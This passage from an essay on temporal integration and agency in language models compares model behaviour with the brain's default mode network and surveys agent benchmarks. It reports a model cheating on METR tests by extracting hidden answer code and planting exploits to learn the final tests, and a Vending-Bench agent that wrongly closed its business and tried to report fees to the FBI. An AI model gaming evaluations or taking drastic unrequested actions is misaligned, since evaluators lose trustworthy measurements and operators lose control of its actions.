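Retrieving one item is closer to looking something up than to integration. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) gave ten models a more demanding task, using documents that switched between two languages every three sentences or every four. To predict the next switch, a model has to infer the interval from earlier switches and combine it with the number of sentences since the last one. After three sentences in one language, a switch was due on the three-sentence schedule but not on the four-sentence one. At that point, the odds that Llama-3.2-1B gave to a sentence in the other language were about 10 times higher on the three-sentence schedule, and the odds that Pythia-1.4B gave were about 27 times higher. One sentence earlier, when no switch was due on either schedule, the difference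 was small and in the opposite direction. Even these small models were combining information from several places in the text.

### Comparisons with the DMN during stories

Neuroscientists also use language models to predict brain activity. They give a model the story a person is hearing, extract the model's activations, and fit a formula that uses them to predict the signal at each point in the brain. They can change how much earlier text the model receives to see which regions' activity is predicted better with more of it.

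*Incremental accumulation of linguistic context in artificial and biological neural networks* (2025) compares language models with the brain activity of 219 people who listened to spoken stories in an fMRI scanner. The models predicted brain activity well only when the researchers limited them to a few dozen words of context, although they could easily have processed more. Adding a running summary of the earlier story to the recent words improved the predictions in the higher brain regions that integrate information over long periods. The researchers conclude that the brain keeps updating a summary as it listens, while a transformer processes a large stretch of text in parallel. If they are right, a transformer can take a paragraph into account without doing it the way the default mode network does. That is no objection under a functional criterion, as long as the criterion concerns whether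 earlier text shapes the response and not how.

Other studies find that longer contexts do help. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) reports that, for people watching films, short model windows best matched early sensory regions and long ones best matched higher regions. *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy* (2026) reports that, for Cantonese-speaking schoolchildren listening to a story, the closest match was in a parietal region of the DMN. Even there, the average correlation in the selected part of the region was 0.32, or about 10 percent of the variation.

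These matches are better evidence about the brain than about the model. The experimenter chooses how much text the model receives, so a match at 30 seconds isn't evidence that the model would rely on 30 seconds of text without that limit. A slowly changing summary of a story will also correlate to some extent with any slowly changing brain signal that follows the story.

The most interesting comparison for agency is between speaking and listening. Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025), in *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, scanned eight people during about three hours of conversation each, and gave a GPT model between 1 and 32 seconds of the preceding talk. The model best explained brain activity specific to listening when it had 16 to 32 seconds of context, and activity specific to speaking when it had 1 to 4 seconds. Speaking is how a person acts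 in a conversation, so acting went with the shorter windows. But the speakers may have worked out what to say while they were listening, in which case the longer integration was preparation for the act.

A model can also resemble the DMN without a long context. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the brain activity of 170 people who were thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. Larger models matched DMN activity better, but the models received only a short instruction and the name of an object. Similarity to the DMN therefore does not measure temporal integration.

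Two other studies also concern timing, but they examine the order of steps in processing language as it arrives, not how far back the processing reaches. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* finds that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the order in which responses unfold in a language region of the brain. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) finds that such a correspondence grows with model size and context length.

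### Whether AI lacks multiple timescales

These measurements are stronger evidence against Northoff and Gouveia's claim that AI lacks the brain's timescales than the networks that engineers built with several speeds, because nobody chose the speeds here. The LSTM of 2020 and GPT-2 both developed a mix of short and long windows by learning to predict text. The power-law part of GPT-2's windows also has no single characteristic length, much like the brain activity that Northoff and Gouveia call scale-free.

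A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. The timescales in these experiments are distances between tokens, whereas those in the brain are durations. If a user replies to a chatbot after a week, the model receives the same input as it would have after a second, unless the software adds the date. Northoff and Gouveia care about timescales that a system shares with the world, and a text model shares them only to the extent that the text reflects them. The gap would be smaller for a model that received camera images at a fixed rate, because its steps would correspond to fixed lengths of time.

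Of the four senses of temporal integration, the autocorrelation studies address slow ongoing activity, using position in the text as a stand-in for time. The swaps, the scrambling and the language-switching task address integration windows, and their evidence is good because the researchers changed the earlier input and saw a different response. None of these experiments tests mental time travel, because an item that a model retrieves from its context is text that somebody supplied, not an episode in the model's own past.

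The experiments don't test plans either. The language-switching task comes closest, because a pattern established earlier determines what the model predicts at a particular later point. But the model is continuing someone else's pattern. It hasn't decided on anything, and it doesn't give up any other option by following it.

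## Studies of AI agents on long runs and without a task

A language model on its own retains nothing once a session ends. An AI agent combines a model with a scaffold, software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions it chooses and stores notes for it to read later. This lets the agent work on one project for days, even if the model's context window never holds more than part of the record.

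### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measurements of AI agents on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. On a logarithmic scale of time, a curve of this kind has the form

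P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 80 percent of tasks that take a person 3 hours, and 25 percent of those that take 36.

Horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

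METR has since added much longer tasks and published the new results in November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

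The week in GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is how long the tasks take a human, so it doesn't show that the model integrates information over a week. METR describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, and says that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. One reason is that agents often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite it. An agent that does this may have less to keep track of than the person would.

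METR's idea of a single task is related to integration. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. To succeed, an agent must use its earlier results, whether they are in its context window or its notes.

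A long horizon is therefore indirect evidence of a long integration window. The same tasks also require skill, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from that window. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. An agent must retain some record of a mistake to adapt to it, but its reasoning can improve without it remembering anything for longer.

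Cheating further weakens the link between a model's time horizon and its integration of information over time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated these runs, and trusts neither figure. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Copying an answer doesn't require remembering the steps that lead to it, however long those steps would take without cheating. In another task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would be. This requires more integration, because the model could benefit only by using the information later.

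The tasks also never require a system to honour decisions made before the task began, which are the part of the past that matters most for planning agency. A system could therefore have a time horizon of a week without showing that it can do this. METR makes the tasks self-contained, so that neither agents nor people need to know about earlier conversations or an unfamiliar company's code, and it compares its human testers to new hires. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are connected to other tasks, and that goals may change during a project. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that its tasks involve no other agents and that mistakes are penalised in very few of them.

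Agents seem to do worse without such tidy conditions. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons for real research work are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart. Poor use of older information could be part of the reason, but so could vague goals. Some of METR's newer tasks also require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Poor judgment is a different weakness from forgetting, because an agent can remember a bad plan and follow it for a week.

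### Staying coherent in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests long-run coherence more directly. An agent manages a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. These tasks are easy on any one day, so an agent that does well for weeks and then fails has probably lost track of something. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, far more than the models could process at once, so the agents had tools to store and retrieve notes.

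Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, did not restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

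Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these failures and when the context window filled up, so the agents don't seem to have failed simply because they ran out of memory. In the run in which the agent contacted the FBI, part of the problem was that a false belief about one delivery shaped each later decision, and the agent didn't correct it in light of later evidence. The agent was integrating information over time, so a useful test of agency would also have to check whether a system revises the information it carries forward.

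Results improved within a year. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 on average in a revised version of the test that lasts a simulated year, while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished with about $570. But profit doesn't measure coherence alone, because an agent that bargains better with suppliers will also make more money.

### Where the plan was during the Bun port

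Real projects that use AI agents usually involve people too. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, published an account of porting it (converting it to a new language or platform) in 11 days with about 50 workflows and one supervising engineer. Several things could have kept the work on course for that long.

The old program could keep the work consistent without an agent remembering a decision from the week before, because it already defines what the new program has to do and anyone can check a converted piece against it. The workflows can fix the order of the steps in advance, and stored files can show which parts are finished. The engineer could notice when a piece didn't fit and send it back. The models may have contributed a great deal of skilled work, each over a few hours, while the engineer kept track of the plan that connected it.

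The port's success is consistent with all of these possibilities. One could learn more by repeating part of the port with a change, such as deleting the notes halfway through, replacing the model, or sending the engineer away for two days. If the work continued smoothly after a change of model, the plan must have been available outside the model. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks much recent AI progress has come from the models' surroundings, including code interpreters, verification and scaffolds, and not from the models. That would fit the Bun port, although a weak model in the same surroundings might have achieved very little. Whether the surroundings count as part of the agent is a separate question.

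### Agents with nothing to do

The DMN is active when a person has no particular task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested what AI agents do in the same position, using six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google. A scaffold called each model in cycles, each time giving it its full history of messages and thoughts and a prompt that included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". The model could save notes and write to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for a total of 18 runs.

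In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent based on OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies and came up with an algorithm in which simulated ants leave repellent trails as well as attractive ones. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a simulation, but could not run it. In the tenth cycle, it checked the code in its reasoning and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by writing to the operator. It opened its notes instead, and changed its method to predict broader types of action. In the remaining seven runs, the agent mostly philosophised about its own nature.

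The o3 run is a fair example of earlier decisions guiding later ones. Nobody asked the agent to debug in cycle 10, and the debugging made sense only because of what it had chosen to do in cycles 3 to 9. But the scaffold supplied the full history each time, so the run required little more than a long integration window. The run was also a weak test of commitment, because it lasted only ten cycles and nothing competed with the project.

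The prompt and the loop contributed a good deal to the patterns that Szeider calls spontaneous. The prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and requires it to choose what to explore, which is a kind of task. It also describes the agent as existing in cycles and having lasting memories, which encourages thoughts about its own existence. The scaffold passed each output to the next cycle through a template for reflection and planning. Given that template, it is unsurprising that all the agents developed loops of reflection and planning, which Szeider presents as a finding.

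The operator influenced some runs too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the point was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose "emergence" as its first subject. A Claude Opus 4.1 agent asked the operator about their interaction in terms of game theory. The operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent concluded that being finite creates meaning.

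The patterns depended on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider used low "temperature" settings, between 0 and 0.2, which make a model choose its most probable next word nearly every time. Three runs from the same prompt would then tend to start alike, so they are weaker evidence than three independent observations. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, though, because Grok 4 ran at a temperature of 0 and showed all three patterns. Szeider didn't compare different prompts or remove the memory, so we can't tell from the study which tendencies came from the model and which from the setup. All six models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

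In another part of the study, Szeider gave the record of every run to each of the six models and asked the model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (on a par with a mature human's). Grok 4's ratings averaged 1 after its own runs and 9.3 after runs by Claude Sonnet 4. Only the history differed, so it clearly affected the answer, even though the Claude runs weren't Grok's own past. Any model can take over another model's history as if it were its own, so these ratings are poor evidence of experience and a reason to be cautious about treating sensitivity to history as a sign of a lasting self. Szeider doesn't claim that the agents are conscious, and thinks the patterns most plausibly come from training on human text.

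It is also unclear whether the activity was endogenous, like that of a resting brain, which continues without being restarted from outside. The topics came partly from the model, but the scaffold started each cycle by calling the model again, and the activity stopped when the scaffold stopped.

### Artificial daydreaming

Some designs try to copy resting brain activity more deliberately. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern proposes a "day-dreaming loop" as a language model's equivalent of the default mode network (DMN). While the system is otherwise idle, a program picks two stored facts at random and prompts a model to look for a connection that isn't obvious. It then prompts a model to rate the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program saves the good ideas to the same store, so later combinations can use them.

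A store of 10,000 facts contains about 50 million pairs, and each idea added to it creates another 10,000. Almost all of these pairs are worthless, so finding a useful one is expensive. Gwern guesses that the search might multiply the cost of using a model by up to 20. Few ordinary users would pay that much for an occasional insight.

This loop would integrate information over time, since it could combine a fact stored today with one stored a year ago. Unlike the replay in Dohmatob and colleagues' model, which corrects the values that guide action, Gwern's loop needs no goal, and an amusing pun counts as a success. To be relevant to agency, the loop would also need a way for saved ideas to change what the system does. Gwern links the loop to the DMN because people tend to daydream when the network is active, but admits not knowing how the brain does it. The essay gives an algorithm and sample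 prompts but reports no tests of them.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, built and tested a module named after the brain's default mode network (DMN). Their agents are characters in a simulated town, controlled by the language model Llama-3-70B. When a character is relaxing, and occasionally at random during a task, the software switches it to the DMN module. The module prompts the model, as the character, to replay a past event or rehearse a planned one, to reflect on its own personality and other people's thoughts, or to let its mind wander.

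Dong and colleagues added one part at a time to a basic agent modelled on those in Park's simulated town. Three people rated the characters' behaviour in an interview, a confession and a coffee tasting, on scales from 0 to 5.

| Version | Consistency of character | Variety of behaviour | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 3.46 | 2.73 | 4.21 |
| With replay and rehearsal | 3.33 | 2.98 | 4.42 |
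| With reflection on self and others | 4.83 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| With mind wandering | 3.50 | 3.93 | 4.27 |
| Full design, including emotions | 4.83 | 3.89 | 4.57 |

Mind wandering made the characters less predictable. After failing the interview, one recalled a book about protecting animals and visited an animal shelter, while others took a walk or talked to a friend. Reflection made the characters more consistent. Replay and rehearsal, the closest of the three to mental time travel, had little effect on predictability or consistency, although characters that had rehearsed an event had steadier emotions.

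The team also simulated an experiment on learned helplessness, the tendency to give up after one's efforts have made no difference. In the group of people most affected, 50 percent failed to stop an unpleasant noise they could have stopped. In the same condition, 5 percent of basic agents failed, compared with 61 percent of agents with the reflection part and 11 percent of those with replay and rehearsal. But agents with a model of emotions and no DMN module also came close to the human figure, at 55 percent, so the module isn't necessary for the effect.

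These results concern how human the characters seem in a few short scenes. None measures how long past events continue to affect the characters' behaviour. Characters store new commitments, such as a promise made in conversation, in a "memo", and their schedules change to match. This memo probably contributes more to long-range action than any other part of the design. Dong and colleagues place it in the module for goal-directed thinking, not in the one they call the DMN.

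### Remaining the same interlocutor

In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, a system passes the memory dimension if, without a reminder, it retains important facts across sessions, keeps track of when it learned them, and brings them up only when they are relevant. For example, if a user mentions a food allergy in their first conversation and asks for a meal plan in their fifth, the assistant should account for the allergy. To pass the goals dimension, a system must keep its objectives until it completes or openly revises them, and put accuracy and safety ahead of pleasing the user.

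A system must also keep applying a correction after it is made. In another example, a user has favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The assistant suggests aspirin for a painful infection, and the user objects. The assistant then suggests an antibiotic that carries the same risk, so it has responded to the correction without applying it to its next suggestion. The remaining dimensions allow a system to change its tone or opinions if it says so and has a reason, and require it to stay within its declared role.

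The framework leaves protocols and thresholds to later work, including how many sessions a system must handle and how many lapses it may have. The allergy example could easily become an experiment. A researcher could tell one copy of an assistant that the user has a nut allergy and another that the user likes jazz, wait several sessions, and ask both for a dinner menu and a playlist. The allergy should change the menu but not the playlist. Repeating this with longer gaps would show how long the information continued to affect the assistant's responses.

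*The Narrative Continuity Test* also claims that current systems can't meet its requirements at any scale, because a model keeps no state between calls. It treats what companies call memory as retrieval, since the software stores notes and inserts them into the prompt. But the conditions for passing describe conduct. If the software inserted the note about the allergy whenever food came up and left it out otherwise, the assistant would meet much of the memory requirement. A person who checks a diary before cooking for a guest also relies on retrieval. The failures in the examples may be common, but they don't show that a better scaffold couldn't prevent them. To exclude retrieval in principle, the framework would have to require a particular mechanism, and conduct alone would then no longer be enough to pass.

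Watching a system over many sessions can show that its behavior is sustained and depends on its history, and the evidence can be very good when the histories are controlled, as in the menu experiment. But the user sees the same nut-free menu whether the allergy was recorded in a file, in the context window, in weights that changed after the first conversation, or in a reminder added by an employee. Telling these apart would require inspecting the system or removing its parts one at a time.

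The same is true of activity that seems to come from the system itself. Suppose the assistant writes on Thursday, without being asked, to say that the restaurant the user has booked for Saturday cooks with peanut oil. The message would read the same whether the assistant had been going over the week's plans in something like a daydreaming loop or a timer had called it with an instruction to check the user's calendar.

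## Whether a test taken from brains can be applied to machines

Some philosophers think that if an old fact changes what a system does in a new situation, as with the message about peanut oil, it makes no difference whether neurons or files carried the fact. Others think agency depends on something files and processors lack, such as a body that keeps itself alive.

### The functionalist case

Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, which criticises a version called computational functionalism, explains that "what a system does" includes its internal organisation as well as its outward behaviour. In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) describe computational functionalism as the view that the same mental process could run on neurons, transistors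 or pencil and paper, as long as the operations that turn inputs into outputs are the same.

Temporal integration matters to an agent because it lets earlier events guide what the agent does now. If so, any system in which earlier events guide action in the same way has what matters for agency, and the default mode network (DMN) is just one way of achieving it. Barandiaran and Almendros, who reject this view, concede that anyone who holds it will struggle to deny that language models are agents. In their example, a person reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella. A language model can draw the same inference from the forecast, and although it can't pick up an umbrella, it could send the signal that closes a car's window.

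*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as having "functional agency" if it chooses actions that serve some objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts its behaviour when that relation changes. A thermostat does not qualify because it has no model of outcomes and always responds to temperature in the same way. A robotic gripper qualifies to some degree if it adjusts its grip when one of its fingers becomes less responsive. To adjust, the gripper must use the results of earlier attempts, so the definition requires some temporal integration, but a few seconds may be enough.

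A functionalist also has to decide how closely a machine must match the brain. Palminteri and Wu, writing about consciousness, compare two approaches. The first is to look inside the machine for the computation that produces the capacity in people. This works only if researchers know what that computation is and can read the machine well enough to find it. Researchers don't know what the DMN computes, since Dohmatob's team thinks it rehearses actions and Yeshurun's thinks it makes sense of unfolding situations. The second approach is to attribute a hidden process to the machine when doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour. This is contentious as a way to detect consciousness, but it suits temporal integration, because an experimenter can control a system's history and see whether its later actions follow from it.

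### The case from living organisation

Barandiaran and Almendros think functionalists require too little for agency. In their account, an agent must produce or at least sustain itself, so that there is a self distinct from its surroundings. Its norms must come from that process, so that what is good or bad for it depends on what it needs to keep going. It must also be the source of its interactions with its environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and chemistry, sugar is good for it because that chemistry needs fuel, and it propels itself.

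They argue that language models meet none of them fully. People and equipment outside the model keep it running, its standard of success is an error measure or a reward that people chose for training, and it responds only when prompted. They make a partial exception on the last point for models with scaffolds, because these models can shape their own later inputs.

Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that sustains itself through action. For example, someone who identifies as a philosopher struggles to get a paper right, and the struggle helps to keep them a philosopher. On this account, the past persists in ways of acting that earlier actions have strengthened, which requires more than storing a fact.

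An artificial agent that keeps notes might develop something like a habit. If it records each method that works and prefers recorded methods, each use of a method makes another use more likely. Researchers could delete part of the record and see whether the pattern recovers, as a person's habits often survive a disruption. But the agent's existence wouldn't depend on the pattern, and Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably want some such dependence before saying that the agent had its own norms.

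Barandiaran and Almendros's objection matters less when the aim is to predict what a system will do. A test of temporal integration can help with that even if they are right that the system doesn't govern itself. A chess program has nothing at stake in a game, but it will exploit a blunder, and its opponent should plan accordingly. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that if an "autonomous agent" is just an automatic system that carries out a series of tasks, language models with the right additions may already qualify.

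Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also accept bacteria as agents and exclude current AI, partly because people fix its objectives in advance. This reason is weak by itself, because natural selection fixed bacteria's objectives and bacteria don't reconsider them. Any important difference probably lies in self-maintenance, which a functionalist can treat as something else a system does. Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions don't mention cells, so in principle a machine that rebuilt itself could meet them.

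### Seth and physical time

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that digital computation is probably not enough for consciousness, partly because of how it relates to time. An algorithm is a sequence of steps, and only their order matters. The computation would be the same whether a microsecond or a million years passed between one step and the next. A living brain can't pause like that because it must constantly resist decay, which ties its activity to physical time. Seth adds that conscious experience seems to flow rather than jump from state to state.

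Seth also doubts that one can separate what a brain does from what it is made of. Some neurons apparently fire to clear away their own metabolic waste, so a perfect silicon replacement for one would need a metabolism too.

None of this refutes functionalism in general, and Seth doesn't claim it does. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* lists fine-grained timing among the functions a brain might perform that aren't computations in the usual sense. A functionalist could therefore require the right timing as well as the right order.

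Timing matters for action. A robot that takes a year over each step of a cycling algorithm will fall off the bicycle. It falls because its hardware runs the algorithm too slowly, and a faster machine would stay upright. As Seth writes, "Computation exists out of time, but computers do not." A test of agency applies to the computer in its surroundings, so it can require that old information arrive in time to affect what the system does.

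Seth's distinction between simulating something and producing it is more useful here. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, but one reply in the forum discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* is that a simulated calculator does add. Combining old and new information seems to be like adding, so a computer that simulates the process also carries it out. But a computer that simulates building a membrane doesn't produce one. Seth's distinction therefore supports the demand for self-maintenance much better than it supports a temporal criterion that no computer could meet. It could also help Northoff and Gouveia, who argued that AI lacks the brain's timescales. A program can simulate slow brain activity in a fraction of a second, so the simulation need not have the brain's timescales. Northoff and Gouveia would still have to explain why an agent needs slow activity.

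Seth's conclusion is about consciousness, which the essay describes as mostly a matter of being. Intelligence is mainly a matter of doing, and Seth accepts that AI can reasonably be said to have some form of it. Pursuing goals is also something a system does, so the argument affects agency only if agents have to be conscious.

Some who replied to the 2025 paper also doubt the conclusion about consciousness. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* holds that unexpected abilities in very simple systems make it unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

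### Seconds, steps or events

A test needs a unit for "extended". Clock time, the obvious choice, can mislead because software can be idle for most of it. If an assistant is told about a nut allergy on Monday and nobody uses it again until Friday, four days have passed but the model has done nothing in between. Keeping information for four days is no harder for an idle program than keeping it for four seconds.

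Counting processing steps avoids this problem. An agent that makes 5,000 model calls in an hour has many chances to lose track of its aim. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, count steps such as model calls, tool uses and memory changes, and point out that users think in larger units, such as conversation turns or whole tasks. Steps are good for comparing two versions of an agent, but not for comparing an agent with a person, because nobody knows what would count as one step of a brain.

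Events in the world are probably the best unit for measuring how long an agent must retain information. A greenhouse agent has to remember which bed is for tomatoes from planning until harvest, and an assistant has to remember an allergy from the first mention until dinner. Fast machines, slow machines and people then face the same requirement, and the interval is hard to bridge because of what happens during it, such as other jobs or misleading news. Somebody still has to choose the events, and the choice depends on the goal, so probably no single length of time applies to every agent.

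Information may also arrive within the chosen interval but never come together. Perrier and Bennett separate two conditions. In the weaker one, each relevant piece of information is active at some step in the interval. In the stronger one, all the pieces are active at the same step. If ◇p means "p is active at some step", then

◇(p and q) implies ◇p and ◇q

but the reverse doesn't hold, because p and q may be active at different steps.

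For example, a travel assistant has to find a hotel that is within budget and has wheelchair access. If its software retrieves the budget at one step and the access requirement at another, the assistant can answer correctly when asked about either, and then book a cheap hotel without wheelchair access. Perrier and Bennett turn the two conditions into scores. If both requirements appear in 18 of 20 intervals but appear at the same step in only 8, the weak score is 0.9 and the strong score is 0.4.

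The strong score is useful for diagnosis but is not proof. A model may ignore a requirement that is in its context window. An assistant asked to book the cheapest accessible hotel may also satisfy both requirements without holding them together, by first saving a list of accessible hotels and later picking the cheapest. The booking then depends on both pieces of information, although the access requirement was no longer active when the assistant made the booking.

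### What the candidate includes

Barandiaran and Almendros remark that it is hard to say what "the system" is for GPT. It could be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

Philosophers who ask what might have a mind in such a system face a similar choice. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers several candidates, including the model itself, an abstract function defined by its architecture and weights. Many conversations can use the model at once without changing it, so it fails any test that requires new information to have a lasting effect. A piece of hardware does little better, because a single conversation can pass through many machines. A more promising candidate is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.

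Accounts of what we talk to when we use a language model disagree about services that switch models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory thread of a conversation, so the same quasi-agent can continue after the switch. *Where is the Mind?* argues that there is a new individual for each model. If the second model keeps a promise that the first one made, Chalmers can say that the same quasi-agent made and kept it, while on the other view a different individual kept it.

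Perrier and Bennett study the scaffold because it determines which information reaches the model, and because researchers can record what it does. Miehling and colleagues go further and suggest that a group of AI agents working with people and tools may have agency as a whole. If so, the engineer who supervised the Bun port could be part of the agent that kept to the plan.

A test can leave open which of these is the true individual, but it has to name the candidate in advance and include everything the candidate needs to pass. If an assistant remembers the allergy only because of a file, the model and the file pass together. If it succeeds only because an employee reminds it, a team that includes the employee passes.

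Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on photographs and notes. They say that these give him back the agency that amnesia took from him. At the end of the film, Leonard writes himself a misleading clue, knowing that he will forget doing so and act on it. His decision governs what he does later, as plans do in Bratman's account, though it reaches him entirely through things he has written down. His example weighs against the objection that notes shouldn't count because they are outside the agent.

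They also say that the memory added to language models is sometimes no different from a person's notebook. If the notebook counts for the person, similar notes should count for the machine, provided the machine writes them, finds them when they matter and works out what to do about them. Notes are easy to lose or falsify, but memories also fade and change, and one can measure how reliable each is.

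An agent can keep notes for years without using them to support any plan longer than its current task. *Agents in the Large* (2026) calls an architecture an "agent in the small" when the largest thing it organises is a single bounded task. Such an agent may work for hours and reuse what it learned on earlier tasks, but its scope stays the same as long as its memory serves only the active task. To test for planning agency, one would have to check whether a decision made in one task restricts what the agent does in another.

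### Whether a timer may start the activity

On a strict reading, Potter and Mitchell's condition of endogenous activity excludes agents like Szeider's, which stopped when their scaffold did. But people also depend on outside signals. If an alarm wakes a man at six and he gets up to catch a train, the alarm explains why he woke then but not why he went to the station. A timer can serve the same purpose for a machine, as long as it carries no instructions. After a bare signal on Thursday, the assistant must still work out that Saturday's restaurant is a problem, whereas an instruction to compare the week's bookings with the user's allergies supplies most of that reasoning. An assistant that sets the timer itself, because it plans to review the booking, has a stronger claim to endogenous activity.

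Researchers could test whether a timer explains a system's actions by sending signals at irregular times and without instructions. If the system still took useful actions when they were needed, the timer would explain only when the system woke up. Requiring continuous activity would exclude every agent that consists of separate model calls, while a flame would meet the requirement. The requirement would also have little to do with temporal integration, since something can be continuously active without retaining any information.

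### Whether information guides action

Giving copies of a system different histories can also show how strongly a past event guides action. If chance decides which copies experience the event, researchers can measure its effect as

D = P(action | event) − P(action | no event)

In the greenhouse, tomato seed might be cheap in March for one group of copies and expensive for another. Most copies in the first group decide to keep a bed free for tomatoes, and most in the second don't. Both groups then face the same prices. In April, a supplier offers every copy cheap lettuces that would fill the bed. If 85 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second turn the lettuces down, D is 0.75. The March prices shaped a decision that the agents made themselves, and the decision held despite a tempting alternative.

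The researchers could then erase the record of the decision from some copies. If D fell to zero in those copies, the record was carrying the decision. If D stayed the same, something else was carrying it, perhaps a second file. They should also check that the plan doesn't affect unrelated work, such as watering the cucumbers, and that the agent gives up the plan if the tomato seedlings die.

AI researchers already do experiments of this type, though mostly to improve performance. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered the stored experience of four kinds of agent to see whether they used it. The underlying models never changed, so the agents could learn only through this stored experience. They did not always use it faithfully.

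*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measures how useful a memory is by subtracting an agent's score without the memory from its score with it. On the paper's benchmark, an agent with no memory succeeded 3.4 percent of the time, while one with a common type of searchable memory succeeded 78.2 percent of the time.

A memory can guide an agent without being useful, however, because a false memory can lead it to a worse result. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) sets out rules for classifying how agents respond to records of past runs. Under these rules, an agent can use a record without succeeding, and mentioning a record doesn't count as using it. A separate category covers cases where an agent remarks that a record agrees with what it already planned to do.

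Even complete logs of an agent's ordinary behaviour can be misleading. If an assistant retrieves the allergy note only when the subject is food, conversations with the note will differ from those without it in many other ways. If it retrieves the note every time food comes up, there are no food conversations without the note to compare. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) makes the general point that the retrieval process limits which effects of memory one can learn from observed data. Withholding the note at random solves both problems.

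A system passes the resulting test if D is large when the past information is relevant, is close to zero when it isn't, and shrinks once later evidence shows that the information is wrong or out of date.

### Four cases

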